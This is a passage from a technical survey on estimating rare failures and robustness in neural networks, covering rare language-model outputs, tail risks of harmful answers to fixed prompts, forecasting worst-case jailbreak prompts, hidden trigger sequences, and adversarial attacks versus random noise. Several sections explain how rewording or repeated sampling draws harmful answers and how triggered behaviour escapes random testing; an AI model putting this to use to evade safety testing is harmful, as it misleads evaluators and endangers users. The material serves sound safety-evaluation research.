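P(Z ≥ a) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] / exp(ta),

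where E is the average over all perturbations. The program estimates this average from a sample and chooses a good t. The result can be far smaller than 3/N, but it depends on the sample being representative of the rare large values of Z. Suppose Z is zero except for one perturbation in a million, which flips the output. A sample of 3,000 will almost certainly contain only zeros, and the estimated bound can then be made as small as one likes by increasing t. The binomial limit of 0.1% is much higher, but it remains valid in this case.

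### Rare outputs of language models

With a language model, a tester can draw prompts at random, answers at random, or both. Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) define a distribution over prompts, draw a sample, have a judge mark each answer as acceptable or not, and compute a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval. They call this quantitative certification, though the interval applies only to the chosen distribution and is not a proof about every prompt. They have applied the method to biased answers and to questions about a body of facts. Fifty prompts without a failure give a 95% interval from zero to 7.1%, which is useful for common failures but of little use for rare ones.

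*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduces a benchmark for much rarer outputs. The task is to estimate how often a given token gets the highest logit when a transformer with one, two or four layers runs on random text from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal strings or Spanish words. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random texts, and selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for most of these tokens to get the highest logit even once under plain sampling.

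Two of the methods use importance sampling. One uses the gradient to estimate which input tokens at each position raise the target's logit, and samples those tokens more often. The other takes a random walk through possible texts, replacing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that raise the logit in combination.

The other two methods estimate the probability without searching for texts that produce the target. The simpler one fits a Gaussian to the difference between the target's logit and the highest logit. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's activations just before it computes the logits. It splits each activation vector into a part along one important direction and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder. From 65,000 texts this gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, and QLD's estimate is the share of these that would produce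 the target. The estimate is only correct if the two parts are statistically independent.

The table converts their average squared errors on a logarithmic scale into the factor by which a typical estimate is wrong.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Gaussian fit | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
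| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

An estimate that is off by a factor of five is still useful when the probabilities span four orders of magnitude. But these errors are smaller than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first rescaled each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would normally have.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared unscaled estimates on the same benchmark. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because none of its sampled texts produced them, while QLD tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu also tried multi-level splitting, which relies on small random steps. Such steps make no sense for words, so they applied them to the activations, using a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to activations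 from ordinary samples. The splitting estimates were less biased than QLD's but more scattered. Splitting mostly did better than QLD when over- and underestimates counted equally, but worse when underestimates counted more.

The benchmark becomes unreliable for very rare outputs. An output with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion texts, so its "true" probability in the benchmark has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu also caution that some of the activations their sampler finds may not correspond to any text, and that their estimates are not certified bounds. No one knows whether these results hold for large models, since both papers tested only models with up to four layers.

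Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods that don't search for examples. They imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but treating the output as random immediately gives that hash's probability. QLD is a method of this kind, but it isn't good enough yet. It improved with more samples but levelled off before matching the importance sampling methods, so its independence assumption must be causing much of the error.

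### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can get a refusal many times and then a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 313 harmful requests, with five models and 10,000 answers per request. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When its tokens were sampled at random, it gave at least one harmful answer in 10,000 to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

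Another model judged which answers were harmful, and at these rates even a very accurate judge can distort the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 5,000, a prompt that never received a harmful answer would still have an 86% chance of at least one flag. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge rarely makes this mistake with refusals, but it may do so more often with other kinds of answer.

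Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations that makes refusals less likely. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling, and its estimates largely match. The comparison is only possible for probabilities that 10,000 plain samples can measure, so the paper's smallest estimates, which go as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², have not been checked against plain sampling.

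### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

A developer can test thousands of prompts, but users may send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use a small set of prompts to predict how bad the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. For each test prompt, they compute the probability p that the model responds with a given unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest values of p grow with the number of prompts.

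Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions, −log p for the worst of n prompts falls roughly as a power of n. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. Increasing the number of prompts tenfold has then multiplied −log p by two thirds. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst in 10,000 will have p of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit the power law to the ten highest values in the test set and extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts.

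They tested the method on four models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. To save computation, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence instead of all harmful answers.

| | Power law on the top ten | Log-normal fit to all prompts |
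|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The power-law forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku counted actual answers containing useful instructions. In that test, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

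The largest forecasts covered less than three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but a fit to ten points cannot show that the same law holds at that scale. A rare type of prompt that works differently may be missing from the test set. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use.

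Angell and colleagues combine this kind of forecast with their own estimates, which count every harmful answer. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, put 30% of the 7,725 prompts in a test set and predicted the worst-case risk for the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because the split was random, so almost every request had some wordings in each set. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that the method can predict the risk of new wordings than that it can predict the risk of new requests.

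### The wrong distribution, and attackers

An estimate can also depend heavily on how a request is worded. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Angell and colleagues estimate that Phi-4 gives a harmful answer with probability 9.3 × 10⁻⁷. For a rewording with much the same meaning, the estimate is 0.19. That rewording was the most dangerous of 25, so it isn't typical. But users phrase their questions in different ways, so an accurate estimate for a single wording is of little use for predicting what answers they will get.

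If no input is more than c times as likely in use as in the test, the failure probability in use is at most c times the failure probability in the test. A very low estimate can therefore still be reassuring after a moderate change in what users ask. However, c is hard to know for real prompts, and it can be enormous if someone chooses inputs deliberately.

A model might misbehave only when a prompt contains ten particular tokens in order at a fixed position. With the vocabulary of about 48,000 tokens in Wu and Hilton's models, a uniformly random prompt contains this sequence with probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷. Even an estimator that works perfectly down to 10⁻⁹ would miss the failure, but anyone who knows the sequence can produce it every time. Wu and Hilton suggest testing for hidden behaviour with a distribution that gives every possible input some probability. The estimator would then have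 to handle probabilities like 10⁻⁴⁷, far below any in their benchmark.

Attackers can also exploit the model's own randomness. If a prompt gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries on average, someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

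## Predicting which inputs will change from the margin

Finding an input's margin takes one run of the model on the unaltered input, while estimating how often perturbations flip that input takes many. A flip requires the margin to be at most √2 times the length of the logit change. If perturbations move the logits about equally far on every input, inputs with small margins should account for most of the flips.

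### Typing errors in French questions

People typing French often write "jai" for "j'ai" or "ecole" for "école". *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures how such slips affect six language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The test set has 3,360 multiple-choice questions from seven tasks, including reading comprehension and mathematics. Each question has a lightly edited and a heavily edited version. The edits drop apostrophes, drop accents or replace letters with their neighbours on a French keyboard, with only one kind of edit per question. Heavy editing changes about 5% of the words for apostrophes and 10% for the other two kinds, and light editing changes half as many. On a question asking for 30,000/10/10, Qwen3-14B still gave the correct answer, 300, after light removal of accents, but chose a wrong one after heavy removal.

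The margin here is the top answer's probability minus the runner-up's. For each model, Yu and colleagues sorted the questions it had originally answered correctly into four equal groups by margin, then counted how many answers became wrong. Their counts give these flip rates:

| Model | Light edits, smallest margins | Light edits, other three groups | Heavy edits, smallest margins | Heavy edits, other three groups |
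|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 0.3% | 15.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.7% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.1% | 0.2% | 10.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16.4% | 2.0% | 21.6% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.7% | 0.1% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 9.5% | 0.2% | 11.8% | 0.6% |

After heavy edits, the quarter of cases with the smallest margins contains 83 to 94% of these flips for five of the models and 63% for Gemma-3-4B. The AUROC measures how well a score ranks cases. It is the chance that the score places a random flipped case ahead of a random unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5. Even a score based only on whether a case is in the smallest-margin quarter has an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.85 here.

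Still, 78 to 89% of the answers in that quarter survive heavy editing. A small margin makes a flip possible, but the answer changes only if the edit moves the scores far enough toward another answer. Discarding every low-margin answer would mostly remove answers that were correct and stayed correct.

These rates also leave out answers that were wrong to begin with. After heavy edits, about half of all flips go from correct to incorrect, and the rest go from wrong to correct or from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy can therefore change little even when many answers change. Gemma-3-27B lost only 0.63 percentage points of accuracy after heavy edits, but 5.4% of its answers changed.

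### What repeated perturbed runs add

A tester can also run the model on perturbed copies of an image and check whether the prediction stays the same. Kalita and Singh tested whether this stability helps identify correct predictions once the output on the original image is known.

They altered each image in six mild ways: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of two numbers, the share of alterations that leave the label unchanged and one minus the average change in confidence. They compared it with softmax confidence, which is the top label's probability on the original image. The AUROC here measures how well a score separates correct predictions from wrong ones, not how well it predicts label changes.

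| Image classifiers | Softmax confidence | Logit margin | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks with a retrained last layer | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 |
| Vision transformers with a retrained last layer | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen mixed architectures | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 |

Consistency did worse in every group, and for the convolutional networks in the first row it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, the share of unchanged labels was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.508.

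Kalita and Singh explain this by noting that whether an image's prediction flips depends on its original logits and on how the perturbation changes them. If those changes tend to be the same for correct and incorrect predictions with the same original logits, no score that uses the perturbed runs can separate the two groups better than the best score computed from the original logits alone. When they compared images with similar margins, the size of the logit change separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of only 0.515.

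The size of the logit change was almost unrelated to the margin (rank correlation −0.02 for the convolutional networks). Predictions therefore flipped mostly on images with small margins, which could already be identified from one run.

A stable prediction can also be wrong. On a set of retinal scans, one network recognised only 12% of the images that showed drusen, a type of deposit under the retina. Its wrong predictions for those images were as stable as its other predictions.

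Consistency helps when the original output is misleading. On images that already contained noise, it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Checking only whether the prediction stayed the same after blurring worked even better, at 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin, because blur removes some of the noise that caused the error. Consistency also separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83 when the attack could change each coordinate by up to 2/255. Softmax confidence scored 0.37, worse than guessing, because the attack makes the network assign very high confidence to the wrong class.

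Neither advantage is dependable. Adding the consistency measures to a confidence-based detector trained only on clean images improved its AUROC on noisy images by only 0.009. An attacker who also optimised for stability reduced the AUROC for detecting attacks to 0.09 at 4/255, but only 6% of those attacks still changed the prediction.

### A threshold taken from other images

To apply the flip inequality, a tester needs the length of the logit change, which they can measure only by running the model on the perturbed image. That run also shows whether the label flipped, so checking the inequality on the same pair of images tests only whether the code is correct.

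To make a real prediction, Kalita and Singh take the threshold from other images:

1. Perturb 1,000 calibration images in all six ways. No labels are necessary.
2. For each image, multiply its largest logit change by √2.
3. Find the value that about 95% of these numbers do not exceed.
4. Certify a new image if its margin is larger than this value.

The method applies conformal prediction, which uses past cases to set limits for new ones. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the probability that it receives a certificate and still flips is at most 5%. In 84 runs, the method certified 23.2% of images on average, and 0.02% of all images were certified and still flipped.

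This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the 5% is a share of all images, not of certified ones. On CIFAR-10, the method certified only 1.2% of images for the convolutional networks, so the guarantee would have held even if every certified image had flipped. The low flip rate among certified images was measured, and the guarantee does not ensure it. These certificates also differ from the proofs in earlier sections, which cover every perturbation in a set for one particular input.

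### Why a large margin is not a large radius

Calibration routinely rescales a model's logits, which changes every margin without changing any decisions. Yu and colleagues divided each model's scores by a temperature, a number chosen to make the model's probabilities better match its accuracy. The temperature was about 2.4 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.8 for Qwen3-32B. This cut Gemma's margins by more than half and enlarged Qwen's, so raw margins from different models are not comparable.

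Within one model, rescaling leaves the ranking by logit margin intact. But that ranking can still differ from the ranking by distance to the nearest flip, because the logits respond more strongly to changes around some inputs than around others. The small ReLU network used earlier to compare verifiers shows this:

score = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1

At (1, 0) the score is 1, and at (−1, 0) it is −1, so both inputs have a margin of 1. The first input is 0.5 from the decision boundary, while the second is 1.41 from its nearest boundary point, (0, 1). Near (1, 0), the score changes by 2 for each unit of x₁. Near (−1, 0), both ReLUs return zero, so small changes to the input do not affect the score.

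One correction is to divide the margin by the length of its gradient, which measures local sensitivity. At (1, 0) this gives the exact radius, 1/2. At (−1, 0) the gradient is zero, so the estimated radius is infinite.

A certificate needs a limit on the slope throughout the region it covers, and a gradient gives the slope only at a single point. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, illustrate this with the function 1 + x − 100x². The function reaches zero at about x = −0.095, but its value and slope at x = 0 are both 1, so extrapolating from that point gives a distance of 1. Between −0.01 and 0.01 the slope never exceeds 3, but dividing the value at x = 0 by 3 gives 0.33, which is still far too large. A Lipschitz constant that holds only within distance R can't certify anything beyond R, so the certified radius is the smaller of R and the margin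 divided by the constant.

### Testing the ratio on held-out flips

Du and Ma also tested margin divided by sensitivity as a predictor. They studied ELF, a language model that starts from random vectors, refines them over many steps and then turns them all into tokens in one final pass. They perturbed the vectors entering that pass, either in random directions or along the gradient towards the runner-up token, and recorded which tokens flipped.

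In nine sets of gradient perturbations that contained both flips and non-flips, the ratio predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.806 to 1.000, compared with 0.423 to 0.859 for the raw margin. Much of this lead arose because the ratio's score included the size of each perturbation and the raw margin did not. When Du and Ma gave the margin the same information, the ratio's lead shrank to between 0.004 and 0.075, and in four of the nine sets it was indistinguishable from zero. For random directions, the ratio had no consistent advantage. The gradient test also favours the ratio, because its perturbations follow the same gradient that the ratio uses.

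Du and Ma then looked for flips inside the supposed radius. Of 198 gradient perturbations shorter than the ratio, 27 flipped the token. They conclude that the ratio may be useful for ranking but is not a certified radius. A single flip would have been enough to refute the certificate. The 27 cases don't give a general failure rate, because many came from the same few texts.

### CLEVER and gradient masking

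If the gradient at one point is not enough, one can sample gradients at many points nearby. CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), does this to estimate a local Lipschitz constant. For the top class and one rival:

1. Draw many random points within distance R of the input.
2. At each point, compute the length of the gradient of the difference between the two logits.
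3. Divide the points into batches and keep the largest length from each batch.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This distribution has an upper end point, which serves as the estimate of the largest gradient anywhere in the ball.
5. Divide the margin by this estimate.

The CLEVER score is the smallest result over all rival classes. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) caps the score at R because the estimated constant may not hold beyond that distance. The fourth step distinguishes CLEVER from simply taking the largest gradient in the sample, which would usually be too small.

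The CLEVER score is meant to estimate a lower bound on the distance to the nearest flip. A successful attack gives only an upper bound, because a closer flip may exist. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and shows that gradient masking can make CLEVER fail, just as it makes many attacks fail. Under gradient masking, a network's gradients don't help find flips, although the flips still exist (*Measuring the False Sense of Security*, 2022).

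Rounding is a simple way to produce this effect. Suppose a network first rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, and one pixel at 0.49 decides the class. Raising that pixel by slightly more than 0.01 flips the output. But the rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER returns its maximum score, R.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) answers the concern about masking in three ways. CLEVER uses logits, so it avoids the vanishing gradients that occur when probabilities are very close to 0 or 1. It samples widely, so some samples will probably fall outside any small region where the gradients are misleading. For layers with no useful gradient, such as rounding, the extension computes the gradient from a smooth approximation.

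These are reasonable repairs for known kinds of masking, but they don't answer Goodfellow's first point. With a smooth substitute, the estimate depends on how well the substitute represents the real layer. Wide sampling can miss a steep region that occupies a billionth of the ball, and fitting a distribution to the sampled points can't reveal it. CLEVER may still rank inputs or networks usefully, but a high score doesn't guarantee robustness against an attacker.

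### Ranking inputs and predicting the flip rate

A score can rank inputs correctly by risk but poorly predict how many will flip. Kalita and Singh applied every alteration to the same CIFAR-10 images, so the original margins were identical each time. For the convolutional networks, the brightness change flipped 2.8% of predictions and JPEG compression flipped 21.7%, even though the brightness change moved the images about twice as far. The French results show a smaller difference of the same kind, with the same low-margin answers flipping 1.2 to 1.6 times as often after heavy edits as after light ones.

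AUROC can't show this difference because it depends only on the order of the scores. Predicting a rate also requires knowing how far the chosen perturbation moves the logits. Kalita and Singh measured this on calibration images. Their upper limit on a new image's flip probability was the share of calibration images for which √2 times the logit change was at least as large as the new image's margin. For the convolutional networks this limit averaged 22.9%, or 26.8% with an allowance for sampling error, while the actual flip rate averaged 5.4%. The limit is loose because the factor √2 treats every logit change as the worst case, in which it lowers the top option and raises a rival as much as a change of that size can.

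A tester who needs an estimate instead of a limit can perturb a separate sample of inputs and record how often the model's output changes for inputs in each margin range. Those rates apply only to the model and perturbation distribution that produced them.

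## Worst-case distance compared with typical noise

A network can have a tiny certified radius for an image and still almost never change its prediction under random noise. Sometimes this happens because the proof is loose and fails to cover harmless perturbations. In other cases, a small perturbation can change the prediction, but only in a direction that random noise almost never takes.

### How far a random direction has to go

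For a linear classifier, only the part of a perturbation that points at the decision boundary can cause a flip. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extend this to curved boundaries. They measure how far one has to move along a random direction, forwards or backwards, before the output flips, and compare this with r, the distance to the nearest flip in any direction.

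Suppose first that the boundary is flat. Moving a distance t at an angle θ to the shortest route brings the input t·|cos θ| closer to the boundary, so the prediction flips at t = r/|cos θ|. For a random direction in d dimensions, cos θ is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d, so t is typically on the order of r√d. In half of all directions, the input must move more than 82r to flip the prediction for a CIFAR-10 image, and more than 575r for an ImageNet image.

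An attacker who can freely combine m random directions can change the label with a much smaller perturbation than random noise needs. Its length is only about r√(d/m), where r is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label and d is the number of input dimensions. If m is 1% of d, this is about ten times r, which may still be too small to see. Fawzi and colleagues changed an image's label with a perturbation built only from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in random sizes and positions, and the altered image looked the same as the original.

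The √(d/m) rule can fail if the decision boundary is curved. If the region with the original label were a ball of radius r centred on the image, a perturbation of size r would reach the boundary in any direction, so random noise would need to be no larger than an attack to change the label. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that touches the boundary at a point without crossing it. They prove the rule, up to constant factors, when every such ball has a radius of at least about 5d/m times the worst-case distance r. This minimum radius is 500r for m = d/100 and more than 750,000r for a single random direction on ImageNet.

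They did not measure this curvature for real networks, but two-dimensional slices showed nearly flat boundaries except where three classes met. They also tested the rule directly on four image classifiers, and for m between d/4 and d/100 the average distance was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. These values of m are all far above m = 1, a single random direction, where the theorem's condition is strictest.

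### What errors in noise imply

Ford and colleagues tested whether a network's error rate in noise predicts the distance to its nearest error, as it does for a linear classifier. Under the linear formula, a boundary that causes 1% errors at s = 0.1 lies 0.23 from the clean image. For each test image, they found the noise scale that caused 1% errors, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the loss, within a set distance. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance they found was close to the prediction. Nearby errors are therefore about what one should expect from a network that sometimes errs in noise, and no strangely shaped boundary is needed to explain them.

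The distance predicted from one wrong label can be much larger than the distance to another. With noise of scale 0.08, the network labelled a photograph of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which suggests that the nearest such error is 0.246 away. PGD found one at 0.189, but it also found an image labelled "indri" only 0.024 away.

For the noisy images themselves, there is a theorem that assumes nothing about the network. Let E be the set of inputs that the network gets wrong, and let p be the share of noisy copies that land in E. Now enlarge E to include every point within distance e of it. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Christer Borell published in 1975, the share of noisy copies in the enlarged set is at least

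Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + e/s).

If a model misclassifies a fraction p of copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −s·Φ⁻¹(p) of an error. With 1% errors at s = 0.1, at least half lie within 0.23 of an error and at least 99% within 0.47.

Noisy images can therefore be robust only if errors in noise are extremely rare. For the median distance to reach 0.5 at this noise scale, the error rate would have to fall below three in ten million. Training on noise leaves the error rate far higher. One of Ford and colleagues' networks, trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of scale 0.15, reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

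The theorem does not limit how far the clean image can be from the nearest error. For example, a classifier could err on exactly those inputs more than 5.71 away from some clean CIFAR-10 image. About 1% of noise vectors at s = 0.1 are longer than that. Half of the noisy copies would lie within 0.17 of an error, which satisfies the theorem, but the clean image would be 5.71 from the nearest one. The theorem also gives no minimum distance to an error, so a low error rate in noise can't rule out a nearby change in prediction.

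Researchers have similarly argued that nearby flips are linked to errors on ordinary test images. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) shows this link for an artificial dataset, but cautions that the relationship appears more complicated for real data, because some training methods increase robustness without reducing test error. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a result in which nearby flips exist even for a classifier with no test error.

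### Attacks, noise and proofs on the same network

If the certified radius is almost as large as the shortest successful attack, a small radius reflects a real weakness in the network. If the radius is much smaller than that attack, either the proof is loose or the attack missed a closer input that changes the network's output.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured accuracy under both attack and random noise for 229 image classifiers. Many of them came from adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked versions of its images. The noise changes each coordinate by a random amount up to a limit, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Their noise scores count only images that the network labels correctly without noise, while their attack scores count every image. Multiplying the noise scores by clean accuracy puts both on the same basis. These are the results for a ResNet-18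 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct before and after noise up to 0.03 | Correct before and after noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Attacks (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| Attacks (TRADES) | 83.3% | 49.0% | 83.0% | 78.8% |
| Attacks surrounded by many errors (AT-PR) | 86.4% | 44.0% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

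AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks. TRADES trains a network to give similar probabilities for an image and its attacked version. AT-PR runs several attacks on each image and trains on the attacked version with the largest region of errors around it.

*PRBench* reports no certified accuracies, but its AutoAttack accuracies set an upper limit on them, because a sound verifier can't certify an image if an attack within the same perturbation set changes its classification. For the first two networks the limit is zero, so no sound verifier could certify any image, even though more than 92% of images survive the weaker noise. For the PGD-trained network, certified accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 46.3%, depending on how loose the verifier's bounds are.

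A complete verifier can show more precisely how much of the loss comes from real flips and how much from unfinished proofs. Ladner and colleagues' seven-layer network correctly labels 17.5% of all CIFAR-10 images without α,β-CROWN certifying them at 2/255. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of all images, and a real flip exists for the other 10.9%, so most of the loss reflects real weakness in the network. However, that network had certified training, and unfinished proofs may account for more of the loss in a network trained ordinarily.

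### Measures between the average and the worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose a measure that raises the loss to a power q, averages it over random perturbations and takes the q-th root. At q = 1 the measure is the ordinary average, and as q grows it approaches the worst case, ignoring perturbations with probability zero. Suppose the loss is 1 for one perturbation in a million and 0 for the rest. The measure is then 0.000001 at q = 1, 0.25 at q = 10 and 0.87 at q = 100. But a program must find that one perturbation to compute the higher values, so the measure becomes as hard to estimate as the probability of a rare flip.

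In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) object that q is also hard to interpret. They use a tolerance ρ and count an image as robust if it keeps the correct label under at least a share 1 − ρ of random perturbations. To train for this, they minimize the average loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations, a quantity known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). They argue that a few rare perturbations cause most of the accuracy loss in adversarial training, so training that ignores them should lose little accuracy. For two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier, they prove that this loss of accuracy shrinks like 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero, but does not shrink at ρ = 0.

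The same geometry explains why resisting most random perturbations gives so little protection against attackers. If perturbations are spread evenly over a ball of radius e in 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary that cuts off 1% of the ball lies only about 0.042e from the centre. For a linear classifier, resisting 99% of these perturbations is therefore the same as resisting every perturbation of length up to about 4% of the radius. Reducing ρ from 1% to one in a billion raises this to only about 11%.

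Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results fit this picture. They limited both the noise and the PGD attack to 8/255 per coordinate:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy in noise | Images correct for at least 99% of noise | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Rice and colleagues' measure | 85.1% | 84.4% | 74.8% | 3.2% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |
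| Attacks (PGD) | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |

Their method ranks first on the measure it trains for, but last on accuracy under attack. They find that lowering the tolerance ρ raises accuracy under attack and reduces clean accuracy. At the tolerance they selected for CIFAR-10, the method doesn't stop attacks.

In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues reply that adversarial training improves robustness to noise "for free", and suggest there may be little practical need for methods aimed at noise. They report that, of the images each network labels correctly without noise, 98.0% were also correct for at least 99% of noise after PGD training, compared with 94.9% after training on random noise. But as shares of all images, these figures are 82.2% and 89.4%, so training on random noise does better. The 82.2% is almost exactly what Robey and colleagues measured for PGD training.

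Zhang and colleagues defend leaving out wrong answers by arguing that a stable wrong answer is not robustness. That is true, but Robey and colleagues' published formula requires the correct label, so it already counts a stable wrong answer as a failure. Leaving out wrong answers also hides the accuracy lost through adversarial training. The defence holds up better for stronger noise. With noise up to 0.12, the PGD-trained network stays ahead of the noise-trained one even when all images are included.

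A newer method combines attacks with the aim of resisting noise. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive an upper limit on the probability of an error in noise and train a network to lower it. They write the limit in terms of the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Most of the terms cancel, however, and what remains is Markov's inequality:

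error probability ≤ (average loss in noise) / (smallest loss on any error).

When the network errs, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.01 therefore limits the error probability to about 1.4%. The training objective is the average loss under noise, as in ordinary training on noise, but the paper's program estimates it by drawing attacked images and giving less weight to those with the highest loss. The paper reports consistent gains in accuracy under noise, but its derivation offers no guarantee against an attacker.

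### Which question to ask

Cohen and colleagues argue for certification because a defence that survives one attack may fail against a stronger one, and the record up to 2019 supports them. Researchers had by then published hundreds of papers on defences, but Ford and colleagues knew of only one whose reported robustness a third party had confirmed. *PRBench* contains a more recent example. A network trained with Robey and colleagues' method kept 41.8% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack and 33.5% under a twenty-step one, but its accuracy fell to zero under Carlini and Wagner's attack.

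A certificate rules out successful attacks only within its perturbation set, and an attacker has no reason to stay within that set. Ford and colleagues note that even the one confirmed defence, a form of adversarial training, remained sensitive to slightly larger perturbations.

Mangal and colleagues argue for estimation. They point out that when nobody is trying to cause a failure, some nearby inputs are so unlikely that failing on them is acceptable. They also find the usual certificate too weak in one respect, since it covers only the inputs that someone checked. An estimate over the real distribution of inputs would address both problems, but that distribution is usually unknown, so they suggest using a standard one instead.

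Resistance to small pixel changes can be a poor guide to how a network handles image corruption outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues' survey lists blur, rain, changes in brightness and transmission errors among such corruptions. Ford and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on corruptions of this kind. On the most severe loss of contrast, an ordinary network was 85.7% accurate, while one adversarially trained to resist small pixel changes was 55.3% accurate. This supports the complaint that norm balls miss the changes that matter. But a network trained on Gaussian noise of scale 0.1 did worse still, at 19.4%, even though that training had raised average accuracy on shot noise, another kind of random pixel noise, from 59.3% to 91.8%.

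Much of the evidence for statistical estimation has the same weakness as worst-case certificates. It uses independent noise on every pixel, which is easy to sample but no more typical of deployed inputs than a worst-case perturbation in a small ball. The argument for estimation holds when the samples reflect changes that a camera or scanner actually produces and there is no attacker. Spam senders, by contrast, can rewrite a message until it gets through, so a filter's flip rate under random edits is a poor guide to how often they will succeed.

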